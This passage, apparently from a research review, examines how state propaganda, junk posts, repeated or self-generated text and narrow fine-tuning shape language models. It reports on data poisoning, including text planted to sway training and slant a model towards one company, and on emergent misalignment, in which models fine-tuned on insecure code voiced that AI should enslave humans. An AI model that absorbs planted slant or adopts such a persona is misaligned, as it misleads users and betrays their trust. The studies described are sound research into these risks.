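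Companies rarely disclose what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised state phrases. They chose 1,000 sequences of 20 words especially distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. This was at least as high as their rate for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, and the state phrases weren't easier to guess, since their openings had more varied endings in a sample of Chinese web text. The models had very probably seen the material, but the test doesn't show whether they represent the slogans as slogans.

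In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from two widely used training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Their definition of state media includes the BBC, and they used an existing database to separate editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. Controlled outlets produced 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

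Much of the rise reflects a decline in state media as a whole, which shrank from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of English pages to about 0.18%. The number of controlled pages more than doubled around 2016, but the jump in late 2024 apparently happened because independent publishers began to block the crawlers that collect web text. The labels also affect the result. Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and by 2025 the database had reclassified the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media rises from 33% to 82%.

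In languages with little text on the web, state media can be a major source. It accounts for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. More than half of the Uyghur state-media pages come from controlled outlets. The figure for Chinese is only 0.2%. This is compatible with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, because they counted copied passages wherever they appeared, whereas Li, Haider and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites.

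The number of rival accounts of the same events available to a model also varies by language. Li, Haider and colleagues compared state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine. One Russian outlet, for example, wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia annexed it. In English, the Russian outlets had published about 50 times as many articles as the Ukrainian ones, and more than 1,100 of 1,476 topics contained only facts from the Russian side. In Russian and Ukrainian, 197 of 247 topics contained at least ten facts from each side. Independent news will fill some of the gap in English, but English-language state media alone would give a model little to compare.

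### Continued pretraining on scripted news

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. Pretraining many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text would have been ideal, but it was too expensive. They trained three copies of Llama 2, each on a different kind of Chinese text. The first received news articles that the government had scripted. The second received unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The third received random web text of similar length from CulturaX, excluding any documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

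The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. They then fine-tuned every saved version and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions, most of them in English, so that the models could answer questions.

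The test consisted of 144 prompts in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, such as whether its local elections are fair. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. A model that training had not affected should win about half of these comparisons. After 6,400 scripted examples, which amount to at most 3.3 million tokens, the model won almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. After all 64,000 examples, the models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" roughly as follows:

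| Text added to training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Random web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state news | No, its political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted state news | No, it is a democracy that reflects the people |

All three copies trained on the same number of examples, so the amount of training can't explain why scripted news had the strongest effect. Exposure to Chinese can't explain it either, because the random web text was also Chinese. The unscripted articles covered broadly the same subjects in the same years, so the additional slant from scripted news didn't come merely from training on news about China. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model had not just become more positive in general.

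However, the matching was coarse. Waight and colleagues merged 110 topics into broad groups such as business or local politics, so two matched articles could describe quite different events. If the scripted articles mentioned national leaders more often than their counterparts did, the frequency of those mentions could explain part of the difference. Consistent wording could also explain part of it. The researchers expect consistent wording to make a message easier for a model to learn, and Krestnikov's experiments on consistent errors suggest the same. The study by Waight and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of the scripts' content from the effect of their uniform wording.

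The unscripted articles also came from newspapers under state control, so the experiment compares news under tighter and looser control. No copy of the model was trained on independent reporting of the same events, either alone or mixed with the scripted articles. The results therefore can't show whether a model trained on both learns to distinguish them.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and the model trained on scripted news again gave the most favourable answers. Some favourable answers may reflect ignorance. When asked about local elections, the model trained on random web text called them fair and added that China has a multi-party system, which is misleading at best. The error bars cover differences between prompts, not between repeated training runs,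 but the main result reappeared with a smaller set of LoRA parameters and with Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

A bigger concern is that the experiment may not imitate real pretraining well. The scripted news came last in training, and recent text tends to have more influence than earlier text, as Lu and colleagues found with safety text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. The slant also weakened when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so English fine-tuning may have left much of the model's behaviour in Chinese unchanged.

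### What the spread to other languages suggests

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but they also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. Of these three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Answers changed less in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which have little written overlap with Chinese, and changed to some extent in English.

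This pattern is weak evidence that the model learned new associations between particular words rather than an abstract idea of how the Chinese government presents itself. An abstract idea should be available in Spanish as well as in Japanese, whereas this change seems to depend on shared tokens. But shared characters can't explain the effect on English, and a model might have a general concept that influences its answers mainly in the language in which it learned it.

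Waight and colleagues measured only the slant of the answers. They didn't probe the model's activations, and they didn't ask it to identify a scripted article, work out who had written it or point out its loaded phrases. A model could win 80% of the comparisons whether its internal feature for official messaging had become clearer or weaker.

### Differences between languages and countries

If commercial models have learned from the same material, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing their original language. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other questions.

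When a language model judged the answers, the rate for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also answered more favorably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The difference for China also appeared in answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's media were, the more favourable the models' answers about that country tended to be in its own language, relative to English. For countries with the freest media, answers in the local language differed little from those in English or were slightly more critical. The trend remained with Spanish or Chinese as the baseline instead of English, and it did not appear in answers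 to questions about the United States or China.

These audits are correlational. In a country with controlled media, people may censor themselves online or sincerely hold different views, and their posts also enter the training data. Post-training could also create a slant. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of Waight and colleagues' prompts, in English as well as Chinese, and its developer may have caused this directly.

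*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from three families mostly gave answers near the centre of American politics before instruction tuning, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Afterwards, all three families were close to the average position of strong Democrats. By contrast, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a strong correlation (r = 0.88) between models' stances on eight policy issues and the stances in training data. These findings could both be true if post-training moves a model's overall position while the training text still influences how its views differ from one issue to the next.

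Post-training could explain the gap between Chinese and English answers only if it affected the two languages differently, which is quite possible if most of it takes place in English. But then it might only be hiding a slant in English that stays visible in Chinese, and the slant would still come from the pretraining text. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone and that each has other, possibly more innocent, explanations. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results together better than the alternatives do. They also report replicating the phrase test and the two main audits with the newest models available at publication.

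*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) later supported the causal claim with a different kind of political text. It trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on political content from Wikipedia and another on matched content from Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's Grok model. Both copies then debated users with different political profiles. The Wikipedia copy adopted left-wing users' positions 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' positions, while the Grokipedia copy adopted them 1.2 points less often. Neither encyclopaedia is state propaganda, but the result suggests that political text can change whom a model agrees with, as well as what it writes unprompted.

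A model's answers can also shift towards a government's position without any training on it, if a search system inserts news articles into the prompt. Li, Haider and colleagues tested this with questions about 251 disputed territories. Supplying a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. The articles don't change the model's parameters, so this result is not evidence about training. But their influence makes chatbots that search the web harder to audit, because a slanted answer may come from an article the chatbot has just retrieved.

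### Looking inside the models

A model's answers can be a poor guide to its internal features. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used 84 unfinished sentences to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank. Afterwards, it described the foundation as conservative and listed its positions. The sentences' activations along the partisan direction from the earlier study of tweets spanned a range of 1.75 before post-training and 0.40 afterwards.

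Tam concludes that post-training breaks the link between the partisan features and the model's answers but leaves the underlying structure in place, since steering can still make the model produce partisan text. However, five more specific features, including one for attacks on Joe Biden, were active on some of the sentences before post-training and on none afterwards. Tam also derived the partisan direction from the post-trained model, so a sentence's high score in the earlier version doesn't necessarily mean that version represents it as partisan.

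Even so, the comparison suggests that a model trained on scripted news could answer neutrally after post-training and still encode official messaging clearly.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports the closest thing to a known propaganda feature. It compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, using a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary of features for two or more models and shows which features they have in common. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism appeared only in Llama.

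Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the party feature, Qwen wrote something like propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

The party feature therefore affects behaviour, but nobody has shown that it applies to new cases, such as a press release from a different government. Its origin is also unclear. Comparing the finished Qwen and Llama models can't isolate the effect of state media in pretraining, because they had different developers, training text and post-training. Qwen's refusal suggests that its developer may have trained it specifically on how to handle the subject.

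Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, did compare one model before and after training on political text. The model was GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, and the text was Marxist writing in the tradition of Leon Trotsky. Kronlund-Drouault measured the distance between the vectors with which the model represents certain words:

| Pair of words | Distance before | Distance after |
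|---|---|---|
| Stalin, Marx | 1984 | 2249 |
| Communism, authoritarianism | 1523 | 5345 |
| Fascism, capitalism | 2199 | 385 |

The changes fit the politics of the texts, since Trotskyists reject Stalin's claim to Marx's legacy and regard fascism as a product of capitalism. But Kronlund-Drouault describes the words as cherry-picked, and with thousands of possible pairs, a few will move in the expected direction by chance. The distances also depend on the lengths of the vectors, so two words can move apart even if their vectors keep the same directions. Measuring randomly chosen pairs would have shown how much movement was normal.

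The study also had no control corpus, and ordinary history books about the same people and movements might have produced similar changes. Kronlund-Drouault acknowledges that the effects of this kind of training are hard to measure, and reports that it sometimes also moved apparently unrelated words.

More careful measurements of the same kind would still mainly show that the model had absorbed the texts' opinions. A Trotskyist would place fascism near capitalism, but a model that understood Trotskyist propaganda would also represent this connection as a Trotskyist claim, and could distinguish it from what a liberal historian claims. Kronlund-Drouault suggests that training on several types of political reasoning would let a model consider different ways of thinking, which is close to the enrichment hypothesis, but does not test this.

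No published study seems to have compared a model trained on propaganda with one trained on matched control text, probing each before and after training for features of propaganda, its sources or its techniques. Testing whether propaganda enriches a model's internal representations would therefore take a new experiment.

### Why one developer removes propaganda

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how the Latvian company Tilde removed Russian propaganda from the training data of a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They first blocked websites known for disinformation, including outlets under European Union sanctions, which they regard as a legal duty. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and deleted clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This second step removed about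 5% of the Russian documents.

One reason Bergmanis and colleagues give is that propaganda may be planted online for language models to train on. They cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to reach human readers. Their other reason is that even Russian web pages nobody planted disproportionately reflect the state's view of the war in Ukraine, because publicly opposing the war is a crime in Russia, with sentences of up to 15 years. They worry that a model would encode this one-sided picture, and they argue that their text in other languages comes from places where people can disagree in public.

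This is a good argument about slant, and the experiment on scripted news supports it. The filter is a more doubtful way to help a model understand propaganda, because it selects by subject. Deleting Russian text about war and history removes the state's version along with any criticism by exiles and any discussion of how the propaganda works. The loss may be small here, since the model was also trained on Ukrainian, Polish and English accounts. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They didn't train an unfiltered model for comparison or test for political bias, so the filter's benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

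Filtering by website also does little against text that outsiders add to otherwise ordinary pages. Graf and colleagues simulated the usual collection and filtering of web text and found that most of these additions were removed. They estimate that the rest could still affect a larger share of crawled pages than Wikipedia accounts for, though well under 1%.

They also pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a little planted text favouring one company over a competitor. The models came to favour that company, even in comparisons that were not in the planted text. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed much of this preference, removing more of it from the larger models. The slant from scripted Chinese news, however, was still clear after fine-tuning, perhaps because the model was trained on the news just before fine-tuning and the fine-tuning was mostly in another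 language.

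## Can bad text damage a model beyond its own subject?

Scripted news changed a model's answers about China and had much less effect on its answers about other countries. Other kinds of text have had effects, mostly harmful, far outside their own subject. These harms count against the strong hypothesis that exposure to unwanted text improves a model's understanding in general.

### Trivial posts and worse reasoning

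Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* whether trivial social-media posts weaken a model's abilities. They drew on a million public Twitter/X posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini classified posts by content, marking clickbait and conspiracy theories, among other things, as junk. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Each junk or control set contained about 1.22 million tokens.

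The researchers then continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on these sets and on mixtures of them. The models had already been through post-training, and continued pretraining can undo some of it, so the researchers fine-tuned every model on 5,000 instructions before testing it. Llama 3 8B suffered most. The table shows its scores on school science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, on finding information in long texts, and on a measure of how readily it goes along with harmful requests, where higher is worse:

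| Text used for further training | Science reasoning | Long texts | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Filtered web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The two larger Qwen models in the study lost only about 4 points on reasoning relative to their controls, and no more than that on long texts. Xing and colleagues also gave the models a personality test, but the scores were erratic. Llama's psychopathy score was 40 without junk, 29 when junk made up half of the posts, and 74 at 80%.

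The main reasoning failure was what Xing and colleagues call thought-skipping. The junk-trained Llama gave no reasoning before about three-quarters of its wrong answers. Prompting it to criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism instead, thought-skipping fell to roughly the original model's rate after six rounds.

More training repaired only part of the damage. After fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model was still 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts. Further training on clean web pages helped less. Matching the original is a demanding standard, though, since the control model also scored 5 points below it on reasoning. The instructions were general-purpose, so they may have done little to restore step-by-step reasoning.

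### Poor content, short posts or lost post-training?

Poor content seems to explain only some of the decline. Junk chosen for its content lowered Llama's reasoning score by 8.9 points and its long-text score by 7.6 relative to the control. Replacing a fifth of that junk with high-quality posts removed almost all of the difference. The engagement-based junk wasn't unusually repetitive either, since its vocabulary was as varied as the control's and it contained fewer duplicates.

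Post length affected the long-text score more than popularity did. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, training on short posts lowered that score by 16.9 points compared with training on long ones, almost as much as the full engagement definition did (18.7). It also raised the harmfulness score by 28.6 points. Popularity alone had a larger effect on reasoning, lowering the score by 16.6 points compared with 10.0 for length. Like counts aren't part of the training text, so popular posts must differ in their text. The short, popular posts were angrier, more negative and more often about the person posting than the control posts were, but the researchers didn't test which of these differences mattered.

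Part of the damage also came from losing the effects of earlier post-training. Continued pretraining on C4, which isn't considered junk, lowered Llama's reasoning score by 10.6 points, about half the drop caused by the short, popular posts. On long texts, the junk-trained model scored 51 points below the control before the final fine-tuning and 19 points below afterwards, so much of that gap came from a reduced ability to follow instructions. On multiple-choice science questions, however, fine-tuning didn't narrow the gap. With training steps a tenth as large, the long-text gap was only about 4 points.

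Some of the damage therefore seems specific to the junk. Xing and colleagues attribute it to a lasting drift in the model's representations, but they measured only its answers. The result also applies better to a campaign of slogans and angry replies, which closely resembles the junk in this study, than to a ministry's press release, which is longer and more formal than a viral post.

### Copying a document word for word

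Repetition can harm a model even if nothing is wrong with the text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 10% of the tokens came from a smaller set of documents repeated many times, and the other 90% came from documents outside that set. The researchers varied only how concentrated the repetition was, so the 10% could be, for example, 1% of the corpus shown ten times or 0.01% shown a thousand times.

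The damage was greatest at intermediate repeat counts. A large set repeated a few times works almost like new text, and a model can memorise a tiny set repeated many times without using much of its capacity. In between, memorising the copies competes with learning patterns that apply elsewhere. At the worst repeat count, loss on unseen text was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. A simple linear regression with duplicated data showed the same kind of peak, so the peak probably doesn't depend on the details of transformers.

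These losses are more serious than they sound. From their runs without repetition, Chudnovsky and colleagues estimated how loss falls with the amount of computation, C:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

This curve is so flat that, for the largest model, using a third less computation raises the loss by only about 2.6%, so even a small increase in loss can equal the effect of a large cut in computation. At its worst repeat count, the largest model did no better than one trained on fresh text with 67% of the computation. The exact percentage is uncertain because the curve is based on six training runs.

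The number of repeats that did the most damage fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. Extending the fitted trend to seven billion parameters gives about eight repeats, though Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it for exact predictions at large scale. If the trend holds even roughly, a press release that a few dozen newspapers print word for word could be repeated often enough to do harm.

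Developers remove many exact copies before training, but this works poorly when a scripted passage sits among other items on a page. Still, the pages that Waight and colleagues found were well under 10% of the Chinese documents, so the damage should be smaller than in this experiment. Any damage would affect the model's predictions in general. Rewording the release for each newspaper would avoid at least the exact copying.

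### Training on a model's own output

Text can also lack variety without containing copies. When each model in a series trains on text that the previous one wrote, rare phrases and ideas tend to disappear. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects inside the models. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B this way for five generations, and gave matched control models the same amount of fresh human-written text in each generation.

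After five generations, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The controls were necessary because further training on real text also raised Pythia's perplexity, from 23 to about 30.

The researchers examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. A dictionary made for the original Pythia described each later generation less accurately, and adjusting it to the new activations mostly fixed this. But probes limited to the one, two or five most informative features still performed worse than in the control. Probes that could use all the features performed about as well as in the control, so the information was still present but spread over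 more features.

An ordinary probe of the whole representation would have missed this change, because two dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space and reconstruct the activations equally well even if one keeps a property in a single feature and the other divides it among many. By the definitions at the start, a divided property is just as easy to read out but less cleanly separated.

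Gemma's results were less clear. Its late layers changed far more than its early ones, but adjusting the dictionary largely restored the performance of probes that use only a few features. Gupte and colleagues trained only one series of models per condition, so some of the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be chance. News written from one set of government scripts might affect a model similarly, but that text comes from people rewriting a script rather than from a model copying itself.

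### From insecure code to general malice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can damage its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes one that, when asked for three philosophical thoughts, said AI should enslave humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

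Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user said it was for a security course. The models therefore seem to have learned more from what the answers implied about their author than from the code itself. By analogy, a press release presented as an example for a class on propaganda could affect a model differently from the same release presented as news. But when Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the two versions of the insecure code, training on the educational version led to at least as many harmful answers (4.5% to 8.0%) as training on the ordinary one (1.8% to 5.2%).

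In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Ten of these controlled the harmful behaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less harmful.

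### A new feature or an old one?

Narrow training might create a general feature for bad behaviour, or it might activate one that formed during pretraining. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Pretraining text contains many villains, cheats and sarcastic advisers, and a model needs some representation of them to predict what they say. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, activating such a character's representation more strongly is an easy way to produce it, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too.

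In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" in saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. They could extract a working direction for evil after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early versions still steered the post-trained model. But the earliest directions overlapped with the final ones by only about 0.3, so pretraining kept refining them.

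Nadaf tested the causal role of such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B. A common way to find a misalignment direction v is to average the difference between the activations for harmful answers, mᵢ, and for acceptable answers to the same questions, aᵢ:

v = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that this direction may also encode differences in content or style. Nadaf avoided differences in content by giving the model identical answers twice before any harmful fine-tuning, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The directions found for four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

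Removing these shared directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% harmful answers. This is strong evidence that the directions existed before the harmful training and that the training used them. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a post-trained model, so the experiment can't show whether they formed in pretraining.

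In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found individual features in four open models that caused harmful answers when strengthened, and searched for the kind of text these features might come from. The most effective feature in Llama 3.1 8B has the label "Propagandistic Praise", and strengthening it made 24.6% of the model's answers harmful. So a model with ordinary training can have something like a feature for official praise, and that feature can affect answers on other subjects. However, the label only summarises the text on which the feature is active, and the study didn't test whether the feature is also active on propaganda from an unfamiliar government.

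Among a million web documents, the harmful features were most active on stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic or cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent and rarely made them coherently harmful. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote questions and harmful answers inspired by the documents, models fine-tuned on them gave harmful answers up to 10.8% of the time. One explanation Vetter and colleagues offer is that the model had already learned the character, and fine-tuning trains it to answer as that character when it is the assistant. If so, raw press releases should be less likely to cause broad damage than chatbot answers written in the same voice.

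*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that no special character is involved and that narrow fine-tuning simply erodes earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a GPT-4o version that had never had safety training, which is hard to explain as erosion. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds that harmful fine-tuning strengthened a specific direction and did not just move the model back towards its state before post-training. This held for LoRA, the method Waight and colleagues used for scripted news. Fine-tuning all the parameters instead moved the model away from that direction, so the mechanism may depend on the training method.

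Overall, the evidence favours activation of an existing feature. It doesn't rule out new features, because Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect changes only in features already in its dictionary.

Which reading is right matters for studying propaganda. If a few thousand examples can create a general feature, then continued pretraining on press releases could give a finished model a new concept. If the examples mostly activate existing features, a model that responds more strongly to official messaging after such training may only be making more use of a concept it already had. An experiment on a finished model would then be weak evidence about what pretraining on propaganda contributes.

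Activation also offers some support for the weak hypothesis. Features for villains and manipulators presumably come from text with such characters in it, and they affect behaviour on new subjects, as a real concept should. The evidence is less favourable to the strong hypothesis, because these features also make it easy for later training to produce broadly harmful behaviour. Vetter and colleagues didn't have the resources for the direct test, which is to add or remove such documents during pretraining and see whether the features change.

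### Small shares and concentrated doses

These results seem to contradict the 4chan experiment, which worked best with about 10% toxic posts. But the experiments gave models very different treatments:

| Text | Stage | Unwanted text | Share of that stage | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | Pretraining | About 2 billion tokens | 10% | Toxicity easier to suppress |
| Documents about harmful AI | Pretraining | About 5 billion tokens | 1% | Fewer harmful choices after post-training |
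| Scripted Chinese news | After pretraining | Up to 3.3 million tokens | 100% | Answers more favourable to China |
| Short, popular posts | After post-training | 1.22 million tokens, seen three times | 100% | Worse reasoning, more harmful answers |
| Insecure code | After post-training | 6,000 examples | 100% | Harmful answers on other subjects |

The total amount of bad text can't explain the difference. The 4chan model was trained on more than 500 times as many unwanted tokens as the Llama model given popular posts, but its benchmark scores hardly changed.

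The share of bad text explains more of the damage. When 20% of the posts were junk, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning and 89.7 on long texts, about the same as with no junk. At 50%, the long-text score fell to 80. Emergent misalignment shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues fixed the total at 6,000 examples and saw misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code they saw it only at 75%. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, a share too low to produce any harmful answers in their test. Propaganda might likewise change a model's features at a much smaller share than it takes to change the answers.

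The stage at which a model sees bad text also matters, because it determines what training follows. Bad text seen in pretraining is followed by more ordinary text and then by post-training, which can use or suppress the features the model formed from it. When bad text is concentrated at the end of training, little comes afterwards to counteract it. Order also mattered for Lu and colleagues' safety text.

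But late damage isn't always hard to reverse. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's harmful answers to 0.1%, while fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions didn't restore Llama's reasoning. The difference may be that turning down a feature that fine-tuning has amplified is easier than rebuilding a skill.

Differences in the share of bad text and the stage of training could therefore explain most of the conflicting results, but the studies used different models and texts. A proper test would give the same text to the same model at both stages. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) came closest, using a small model and artificial tasks. Each task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily called one misaligned. They varied how often the misaligned answer appeared in pretraining,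 trained the model to give the other answer in every setting, and then fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer in one narrow setting.

For the easiest task, the share in pretraining hardly affected how far the misaligned answer spread to other settings. For the hardest task, raising the share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread, from 7% to 15%. So early exposure can make a model more vulnerable to a later concentrated dose, a risk that the 4chan experiment didn't test. But neither answer in these tasks was harmful, and even the lowest share was nearly twice that of state media among Uyghur web pages.

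## Which measurements inside a model could show real growth?

Most of the studies of scripted news, junk posts and insecure code measured what models write. But a model can give the same answer because it learned a new concept, because training amplified an old one, or because it picked up stock phrases. Telling these apart requires measuring the model's activations. Researchers have four main tools, all of which can suggest growth that hasn't happened: probes, effective rank, learned dictionaries of features, and tests that remove or add a feature while the model runs.

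*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain areas that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. The paper repeats the exercise on a version of BERT, an older language model, with random parameters. A probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews to some extent, and some of the model's main directions of variation correlated with whether a review was positive or negative at p < 0.05. These correlations were weak and, according to the paper, unlikely to survive a correction for the number of tests. A researcher who probes every layer and attention head for official messaging, then reports only the best result, also risks mistaking a chance correlation for something the model learned.

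### What a probe can score without the concept

Part of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing about grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones:

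| Type of probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe does almost as well on nonsense as on grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify. Accuracy alone could similarly give a misleading comparison between a model trained on press releases and one trained without them.

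When a probe classifies whole articles, its likely shortcut is to recognise the outlet, so the control should randomly label each newspaper "official" or "independent", regardless of what it prints. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it may only be recognising newspapers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for position. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model solve a task directly. Because states from early in the reasoning help more often, one control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 in AUC, so they detect more than position. A propaganda study could similarly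 shuffle labels within each outlet, but this only works if an outlet prints both kinds of article, as the Chinese newspapers with scripted and unscripted news do.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes these controls' assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on arbitrary labels. The paper's own type of probe scored 74% on such labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A high score might partly come from the model itself, if its activations identify individual words very clearly. Arbitrary labels therefore shouldn't be the only check.

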